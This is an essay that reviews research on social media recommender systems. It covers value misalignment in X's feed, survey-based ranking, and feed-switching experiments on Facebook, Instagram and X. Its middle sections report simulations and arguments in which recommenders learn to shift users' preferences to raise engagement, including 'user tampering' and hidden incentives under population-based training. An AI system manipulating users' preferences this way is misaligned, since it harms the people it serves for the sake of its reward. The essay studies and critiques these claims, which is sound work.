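People may want to see posts that have little to do with what they care about in life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*. In September and October 2024, they studied 715 American users of X, selected to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, pleasure and caring, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A browser extension collected their For You feed and the posts from accounts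 they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed. Posts expressing tradition, conformity to rules or the security of society were more likely to appear, while posts expressing caring or dependability were less likely to.

They then compared these results with each person's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302. The values the algorithm boosted had a slight negative correlation with people's own, at −0.150. The table shows how these correlations differed by party and gives the same measure for participants' own behaviour.

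| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm boosted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The researchers think replies are the likely cause. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things they want to argue with. In 2023, Twitter also weighted replies much more heavily than likes. If a Democrat answers posts that annoy her, the system may learn to show her more of them, and she may then answer those as well.

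The evidence for this explanation is thin. It rests on 961 recorded actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, as in the paper's overall figure, there were only about 65 replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested with an experiment. When they repeated the main study, they again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.199) but a very slight match for Republicans (0.037), so the result for Republicans is best read as roughly zero.

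Another reason for caution is that the boost for each value seems to be an average across users, which the researchers compared with each person's list. If so, the study shows that the values X promotes in general are not the ones most users hold dearest, but not that X identifies a particular user's values and serves her the opposite. Since the study, X has also replaced its ranking model and reduced the weight on replies.

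Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the institute that helped fund the work, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But the paper found the reverse for likes and reposts, which made up the great majority of the actions it recorded. The paper's results are good evidence that engagement carries information about what people value, and that the kind of engagement matters. A score that gave more weight to reposts and less to replies might fit people's values better without any new data.

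### The trouble with asking

What people say they want is also a proxy, because their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Cunningham and colleagues report that people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make other people angry. When people are asked whether something was "worth your time", most answers land at the top of the scale because that is such an easy standard to meet. YouTube got around this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding".

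Companies can also choose the wording of survey questions to suit themselves. Several platforms have tried out questions until they found one whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. A company can then use an innocuous question to justify a controversial decision to demote some kind of post. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether a post is "good for the world" because the answers matched its measures of misinformation.

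Survey answers are also scarce. An operator sees every click but can survey only a tiny fraction of views without annoying users, so it has to train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told the workshop that the correlation between such predictions and real answers is typically about 0.2, which is weak. Surveys do have one advantage over clicks, because the operator can choose respondents at random, whereas a small minority of users produces much of the engagement.

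Even perfect answers might produce a feed that worries some people. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed for each person using the ten tweets they most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. In the Stanford HAI article, Epstein raises a similar worry that ranking by stated values could lead to feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

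The simulation may exaggerate the problem because it had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. Readers might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if there had been any. The researchers found a partial remedy. Among tweets a person had rated equally, they put the hostile ones last, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

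*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay by Vendrov and Nixon that urged people concerned about AI risk to work on recommender systems, points out that some anger is warranted, such as anger at a government's failure to prepare for a hurricane. A feed that suppressed unpleasant emotions would also bury posts expressing warranted anger. The essay originally blamed recommender systems for a list of social harms, but Vendrov and Nixon later added a note conceding that the evidence for such harms was weak.

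### Ranking for something else

One alternative, which researchers call bridging, is to reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. In 2020 Facebook found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher in quality than comments popular with one side. Bridging still uses engagement, but it gives a few hundred likes from both sides more weight than a thousand from one.

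In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested bridging and related ideas on 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. They used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, so they did not need the companies' permission. Two of their five rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved hostile posts down. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The other two added news from reliable outlets or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

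Across all five, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. (Hostility between parties fell slightly, as a later section discusses.) The result for X is surprising if one assumes that X's own ranking already maximizes the time people spend there. But such changes can also reduce time spent on X, as the ranking for approval by both parties did. That ranking had no clear effect on time spent on Facebook or Reddit.

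Users reported a slightly worse experience with the new feeds on average, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the versions that added news and challenged stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones did not clearly worsen their experience. Users saw these feeds only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones.

A gentler approach is to limit the influence of the few extreme users who post most of the toxic material. Researchers tried this in a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky. According to Northwestern University (2026), people saw less of that material and found the experience about as good as before, or better in some respects. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not hold on other networks.

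Researchers have also tried letting users choose the values that shape their feeds. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a tool that re-ranks a person's X feed according to sliders for each of Schwartz's 19 values. Users could recognise the effect 72.6% of the time when they had set one value and 61.5% when they had set several. Both figures are better than chance, but the lower one is some evidence that people may struggle to tell whether a feed is following a complicated set of preferences.

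Operators have mostly turned to surveys, and five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used them in ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Facebook asks a random selection of viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Based on these ratings, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules picked out as matching people's interests were real matches. A small model trained on the ratings raised this to 63.2%.

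Meta then used the model's predictions to move videos up or down in the ranking, and tested the change on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%. Ratings should improve somewhat when a company trains a model on a survey and then judges it by survey answers. The rise in engagement is more informative, because it means that Facebook could give people more of what they said they liked without losing engagement. The old proxy must have left room to improve both. A change that pleased users but reduced engagement would be a harder test of the company's priorities, and companies seldom publish such tests.

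The choice of survey question also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests, and another whether it had been worth her time. The third, which the researchers devised, asked how likely she was to come back to the app for more posts like it. The researchers favoured the third because it best predicted whether people returned the next day. In a 14-day test, ranking with it increased both engagement and retention.

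The guest who wishes someone would move the chips could still truthfully say that he is very likely to eat more. Answers to the new question and to "worth your time" have a correlation of 0.63, so many videos would do well under either. Where the answers differ, a ranking based on the new question puts the video that brings people back above the one they thought was worth watching.

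## Whether a recommender changes the people it learns from

Measuring what a user wants through clicks, survey answers or questionnaires about values means taking her wants as given. But tastes change, and a feed that someone watches for an hour a day may help change them. If it does, her reactions, which steer the feed, depend partly on what it has already shown her.

The best-known version of this worry comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. A system designed to maximise clicks could show people things they like to click on, but Russell argues that it does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it is easier to find things that a predictable user will click. He says that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to push people towards extremes.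 The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

This argument makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- A recommender can have an incentive to cause a preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants that results from what the system shows.
- Recommenders in actual use act on that incentive.
- Users have in fact changed.

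### One step or many

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item per round. Item A always averages 0.5 clicks per round. Item B averages 0.3 for the first four rounds and 0.8 after that, because by then the user's tastes have shifted towards it.

| Rounds | Total clicks from A | Total clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

A one-step, or myopic, recommender compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows A every time, so it never shows B often enough to observe B's rise to 0.8. A recommender that maximises the total over ten rounds shows B, giving up a total of 0.8 clicks in the first four rounds to gain 1.8 in the last six.

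Engineers can build the second kind of system with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. They usually set a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a click in the next round counts as 0.9 of a click now, and a click in the round after that counts as 0.81. If the toy case runs forever, B is the better choice whenever the factor is above about 0.795.

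So the incentive can exist, but only for a system rewarded over many steps. Russell's example is a system that maximises clicks. If it maximises only the next click, it has no incentive to show B.

The toy case also doesn't show whether the shift is bad, since B could be something harmless, like jazz. The same numbers would fit a user whose tastes never changed and who needed four tries to discover that she liked B. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, makes a similar point about Russell's argument. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may make her next clicks easier to predict by giving her information, without necessarily changing what she wants.

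### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a service that recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the other kinds. The researchers also assumed that articles from the opposing side make a user more likely to click her own side's articles, up to 75%.

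The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the type of user. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. Then it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they liked, since the rule had no effect on them. The strong-left user would click 12 times on average if her feed had only left-wing articles. If her chance of clicking has reached the limit by halfway, she clicks about 11 times in the second half alone.

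Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected users' later preferences. This definition is useful because it doesn't require attributing intentions to the software. It is hard to apply to a real platform, though, because nobody can observe what the recommender would have learned from users whose preferences it didn't affect.

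The researchers also tested a crude alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It performed about as well as the manipulative strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because the software settled on manipulation although a safer strategy worked about as well. The result could also mean that manipulation gains little, but the comparison doesn't settle this, because about three of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarised users somewhat by accident.

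*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared a planning recommender with a one-step recommender. The simulated users' tastes were points on a circle, and drifted towards tastes the users expected the feed to satisfy. At two places on the circle, users chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The planner drove users away from their original tastes and bunched them together in one region. The one-step recommender did the same harm, but to a much smaller degree.

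The researchers scored each recommender's choices by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They then trained another planner to maximise all three scores together.

| Engagement, judged by | One-step | Planner | Planner trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
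| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planner's users were the most engaged, but their former selves would have got nothing out of what they were watching. An operator that tracks only engagement would see the high engagement but not the loss of value by the users' earlier standards.

As expected, the planner in the last column does well on the measures it trained on. It also gets almost 30% less engagement than the ordinary planner, a loss the paper describes as slight. No company would call it slight, since operators launch changes for gains of a fraction of a percent.

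The method might still be useful. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on records of what the users had been shown and what they had chosen, which real operators also have. The model's estimates were too favorable to the ordinary planner, but they ranked the planners in the right order. A company could in principle use such a model to estimate how a new recommender would shift users' tastes before releasing it.

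In both simulations, the researchers programmed tastes to respond to the feed and specified how. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which a planner would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Descriptions of the research often omit these caveats. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, said the study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", but that sentence did not mention that the users were simulated.

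It is also hard to say which changes in users' tastes a recommender should avoid causing. How someone's tastes would develop under a random feed is an odd standard for natural development, and her original tastes are a poor standard if she has since learned something. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can influence what people want. All eight either risk permitting influence that seems wrong or are too cautious to be practical.

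### What operators have put into use

The clearest public evidence that operators use reinforcement learning comes from YouTube. In 2019, its engineers described a recommender that learned by this method to choose among roughly a million videos. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this recommender was only one of many systems that nominated videos for ranking.

YouTube also experimented with its ranking model, which at the time scored each video by its predicted immediate engagement. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a three-week live test in which engineers replaced that score with an estimate of engagement over several days. They trained the estimate on pairs of consecutive visits to the home page. If a user clicked a video, its target value was the engagement that followed plus a discounted prediction of engagement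 from her next visit onward, so earlier recommendations could get credit for later viewing. Sessions in the test group had more engagement time.

YouTube has since launched a system of this type on the page where people watch videos, and then on the home page and in Shorts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, give its basic formula:

score = chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift

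The lift is the future satisfaction that YouTube predicts if the user clicks the video, minus what it predicts if she leaves the page. Suppose one video has a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of making her leave and a lift of 2. Its score is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) × 2 = 1.6. Another video has a 10% chance of each and a lift of 4, so its score is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) × 4 = 2. YouTube would put the second video first, although the user is half as likely to click it, which is the same kind of trade as choosing item B.

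However, the system doesn't plan very far ahead. It learns from what users did over the past few days, so it could detect that a video leads to more viewing this week, but not that a genre changes people's tastes over a year. Its first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and accounting for the chance that users would leave added 0.66%. Gains of that size could come from showing people the first episode of a series they will enjoy, without changing their tastes.

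Other operators' systems tend to look ahead even less. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform, in which a recommender that plans only to the end of the session increased "long watches", those of at least ten seconds, by 15.81% over a one-step version. Kuaishou also uses reinforcement learning in OneRec, its single-model recommender. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says the company tested it on feeds with 400 million daily users. But Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, point out that this training only aligns OneRec with another model's scores and does not optimise long-term reward. Their own music recommender plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, but also only within a session, and they tested it on recorded data.

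Kuaishou also has a more ambitious system that estimates the lifetime value of the relationship between a user and a creator. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), the company first used it to raise revenue from live streams, then tried it on 20% of its short-video feed's users, whose weekly retention rose by 0.021%.

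Some large operators train recommenders to increase later engagement, even when that means losing a click now. Engagement figures can't show whether any of these recommenders has learned to do this by changing people's tastes.

### Selection without planning

Most rankers still only predict what a user will do next. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), nearly every platform ranks mainly by a weighted average of such predictions, as X does. Matveev and colleagues add that the models that search for candidates usually learn to predict the next item too. This is a serious objection to Russell's argument, because a model that never learns what happened ten rounds later cannot learn to sacrifice four rounds for the sake of six.

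But the model is only one part of a larger process, and other parts of that process respond to long-term results. One of them is the choice of what to predict. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker that learns from members' past choices, but gives extra weight to the kinds of choice that have gone with good long-term outcomes. Netflix found this easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning. Pinterest combines several signals of this sort, as *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains. If past data showed that people who watch item B come back more often, a bonus of 0.3 would raise its value from 0.3 to 0.6, above A's 0.5. A one-step ranker would then choose B. (The bonus might be a mistake, since fans of B may have been loyal users all along.)

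Operators keep retraining their models on users' reactions to whatever the previous model showed them. Sometimes this changes only what the system infers about the user. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives the example of a recommender that shows two people the same films, collects their ratings of only those films, and wrongly infers that they have the same tastes. It then keeps showing them the same films. The thesis *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) stresses that such errors can arise even if nobody's preferences ever change, so a narrowing feed is not in itself evidence that the user's preferences have changed.

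Retraining can also reinforce real shifts. For example, a one-step ranker might sometimes show B at random to gather data, much as YouTube's system occasionally moves a random video to the top. A few users see B four times, and their tastes shift. The next round of training picks up their new behaviour, and the ranker then keeps showing them B. It gains from the shift without having sacrificed short-term results to cause it. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) found that, in a mathematical model, several simple selection rules produce runaway interest of this kind, even when users' behaviour is noisy. The loop stayed limited if users' interests reset from time to time.

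In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of its software to random groups of users and keeps the version that does better. Suppose it tests two one-step rankers, and some quirk makes one of them show B more often, which shifts users' tastes. The company would keep the other ranker after a five-round test, but would keep the one that shifts tastes after a ten-round test. Although neither ranker plans ahead, the company has in effect set the planning horizon by deciding how long to run the test.

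Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of selection in simulations. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and say that one-step training can hide the incentive to change users. To test whether it stays hidden, they built a simple game in which a selfish move gains half a point now but loses a whole point in the next round. Ordinary one-step learners made the selfish move, as learners that ignore the future should.

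The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Learners that happened to give up the half point did better in later rounds, so the outer loop copied them. Large populations often ended up making the far-sighted move, although each learner still trained only on its immediate reward.

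They found something similar with a simulated news recommender. Reading about a topic made users more interested in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With the outer loop, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of remaining users also drifted faster and further. A recommender can become more accurate without changing anyone's mind, because unpredictable users leave. But at accuracies below about 60%, the outer loop caused less drift than ordinary training. The researchers also tried rotating learners among separate groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from shifts it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

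Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into their simulation, as the other researchers did. They add that one-step training is no guarantee if something outside the model selects for results. Operators do use such outside selection. Wu and colleagues say that YouTube used to tune its ranking formula with Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search method, and that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou have used formulas of the same general type, which companies tune by similar searches. Meta now also has AI agents testing ranking changes. Some tests are long. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, that measured whether people came back to posts they had saved.

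However, selection through tests is probably much weaker than in the simulation. Population-based training copies a successful learner's entire set of parameters, and Krueger and colleagues note that this gives it more control than Bayesian optimisation has. A company can only pick from the versions its staff or software produce. Its tests can also miss slow changes. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out that a test measures a new algorithm's performance on the users the old one retained, before the new one has had time to change who stays. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Wang and Tonon, 2026), from Huawei, shows that a change can look good in the short run and neutral in the long run, yet lose value overall because users leave.

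According to the 2021 forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but for the algorithms of the time, the gains from doing so would probably be lost in noise and outweighed by the gains from showing people what they already like. Noise is less of an obstacle than the post suggests, because tests on millions of people can detect tiny effects. Kuaishou treats a change of 0.01% in one of its measures as statistically significant. The second objection is stronger, because a version of the algorithm that works by shifting tastes has to beat versions that cater to existing tastes, which show results sooner.

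### Whether users have changed

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, break the supposed feedback loop into three links, all of which must hold for a preference shift to reinforce itself: what people engage with affects what the recommender shows them, what it shows them affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with.

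There is some evidence for each link. Automated accounts that "watch" partisan videos tend to be recommended more of them, although real people watch a wider mix than bots do. Political advertising and cable news can change opinions a little. People prefer material they agree with, but on average only weakly. Because these studies measured different things, they do not together show that the whole loop occurs. The closest work appears to be research on "reinforcing spirals", which mostly concerns television, newspapers and other traditional media, and leaves out the link from engagement to recommendations. A study by DeepMind researchers covers all three links, but only in simulation.

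Some evidence does not fit well with Russell's account of extremists. Highly partisan people seem to be more likely than moderates to engage with content from the other side, and one study found that visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. Such people may still be predictable if they reliably click on things that annoy them. But if a recommender made people more extreme, they would not necessarily become easier to please with posts from only their own side.

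Small average effects do not rule out a problem. A feed could have a large effect on a few people, or slowly change many people through themes that recur for years, and most studies would miss both. But there are limits to how much the feedback loop could change people, because they have limited time and also hear from friends, family and other media.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani propose testing each link in a separate experiment on real users, with the same measures throughout. Researchers have since done more work on the link from feeds to attitudes by changing or switching off the algorithm for real users, as the next section describes. But even clear evidence that feeds change people would not confirm Russell's explanation, since cable news also changes its viewers a little without an algorithm having learned to do so.

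An operator could test the explanation directly by giving one random group a planning ranker and another a one-step ranker, then surveying both groups about their tastes for months afterwards. YouTube had most of this in place for its 2019 test, which compared the two kinds of ranker using the same inputs and network design. But the test ran for only three weeks, and YouTube reported engagement, not changes in users' tastes.

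## What happens when the algorithm is switched on or off

Researchers can test whether a recommender shapes users' opinions by turning it off for a randomly chosen group, which is simpler than comparing two kinds of recommender. If it does shape them, the group's opinions should diverge from those of users who keep it. Researchers have done this on Facebook, Instagram and X, and on X they have also turned the recommender on for users who didn't have it. Others have kept the recommender on and changed what it promotes.

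Nearly all of these experiments measure political opinions, so they test only part of the worry about preference shifts. They often measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

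During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on a large test of its feeds. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed from late September to late December and left a comparison group on the usual algorithm. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers expected a chronological feed to make people less polarised, but also less informed about the campaign and less politically active.

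After the change, people spent much less time on both apps, and they liked, shared and commented less. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose by 36% and time on YouTube by 20%. Those apps also use recommendation algorithms, so the shift may have diluted the experiment.

It also changed what they saw. Both apps showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, while the share from sources in the middle rose.

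But the researchers could not detect any change in attitudes. People on the chronological feed were about as polarised as everyone else, both in their feelings about the parties and in their positions on issues. They also had a similar knowledge of politics and were about as likely to vote.

Two other experiments from the same project had similar results. In one, researchers removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the share of untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5% without affecting polarisation. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

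These are good experiments, and they count against the idea that people's opinions depended on continued exposure to Facebook's ranking and would revert without it. They are weaker evidence that the ranking had never influenced anyone. Three months may be too short to undo years of exposure, and the participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds and could pass on what they found there.

Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to assess the collaboration from outside, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. But he thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

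### The emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues later pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, even though the changes altered the algorithmic feed they used for comparison.

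Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate the effect of the emergency changes. From election day until early March, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than usual. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of that gap.

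As a rough calculation, suppose that 10% of the chronological feed was untrustworthy. The algorithmic feed had 41% less, so its share would have been 5.9%. If the emergency changes had lowered that share by 24%, it would have been about 7.8% without them, and the gap between the feeds would have been 22%.

The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment had been running for almost six weeks when the drop began. It could be larger if a surge in election misinformation hid some of the effect of the changes. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Still, on these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, though by a smaller margin.

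Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That general caveat is fair, but readers would not have learned from it that the ranking system changed partway through the experiment. The criticism is strongest for the findings about misinformation. It also applies somewhat to the findings about attitudes, because the comparison group spent part of the experiment with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. Switching from that version to a chronological feed may reveal less than switching from the normal one.

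### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta experiment could only show what happens when people lose an algorithm they already have. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so the researchers could run the experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to stick to one of them.

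The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

This produced four groups: people who stayed on the chronological feed, people who had the algorithm switched on, people who stayed on the algorithm, and people who had it switched off. The table gives the results as percentages.

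| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities that match Republicans' (average share) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
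| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People were randomly assigned within the first two columns and within the last two, so the fair comparisons are within those pairs. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who prioritized Republican policy issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 points, and the share without a positive view of Zelensky by 7.4 points. None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant.

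When researchers test many outcomes, some will look significant by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This shift is below the usual threshold for a "small" effect, but it took only seven weeks.

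Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.017 in the conservative direction, a change indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off comparison includes about 3,760 people and the switch-on comparison only about 1,200, so the effect of switching on is easier to doubt than the null result for switching off. The switch-off estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal even half as large as the effect of switching on.

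Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The researchers suggest that party loyalties are too firm to change in a few weeks, whereas people may not have a firm view of a recent news story. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views hardly changing, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

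About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension check, the figure was 89%. The main results compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, because people who ignore instructions may differ from people who follow them. Estimates for those who complied were very similar.

People told to switch were also slightly more likely to drop out (22.7%) than those told to stay (20.9%). If the algorithm had driven away liberals, for example, the remaining users would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers calculated how much such dropouts could have distorted the results and concluded that they did not explain them.

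### Why switching it off changed nothing

To find out what the algorithm was doing, the researchers collected the first 100 posts participants would see under each setting. This required a browser extension, which 784 people ran at the start and 599 at the end.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
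| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm increased conservative posts more than liberal ones, but the average participant still saw almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The biggest political change was in who wrote the posts, as the algorithmic feed had less than half as many from news organisations and about a quarter more from activists.

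X's algorithm may have favoured conservatives without anyone at the company designing it to. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the system promoted whatever drew engagement, which at that time happened to be more conservative. On that view, the same system could push opinion to the left in another country. Earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. The feed data are consistent with both Quattrociocchi's explanation and a deliberate choice.

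The researchers think the asymmetry arose because people followed accounts the algorithm had shown them. To test this, the researchers checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Participants whose algorithm was switched on were more likely to follow conservative activists afterwards, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Among those whose algorithm was switched off, the kinds of account they followed did not change significantly.

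These new follows matter even without the algorithm, because they change what appears in a chronological feed. The researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm with those of people who had never left the chronological setting. The first group's feeds contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts, an increase of 60%. If these users had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have kept seeing much of what the algorithm had introduced them to. (The comparison uses the small sample who ran the extension, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

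This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who switched it off were a different group. They had chosen the algorithm or accepted it as the default, in many cases probably years earlier. The researchers infer that the algorithm had influenced them too and that the effect lasted.

The table of opinions gives this inference some support. After seven weeks, people who had the algorithm switched on had roughly the same views as people who had been using it all along. On Zelensky, the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%. One would expect this if the algorithm shifts opinions fairly quickly and then has little further effect. But the two groups were not randomly chosen to begin with, so the match could be a coincidence.

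The main rival explanation for the asymmetry is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who use the algorithmic one. In this study they were older, more often white and more often college-educated, and they used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, someone who deliberately avoids an algorithm may like to be in control, and may react to its suggestions differently from someone who never thought about the setting.

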